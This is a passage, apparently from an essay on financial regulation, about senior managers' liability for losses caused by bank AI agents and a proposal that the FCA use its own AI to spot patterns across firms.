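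If the head of savings had taken those precautions, a case under the duty of responsibility should fail. The customers would probably bear the loss themselves, because a fall in the market is not in itself a breach by the bank. Matthias's gap does exist in this case, and a stricter standard for senior managers would not close it. Mills proposes that the FCA use its own AI to look for patterns across firms, because supervisors who examine one bank at a time would find each of the ten agents well controlled.
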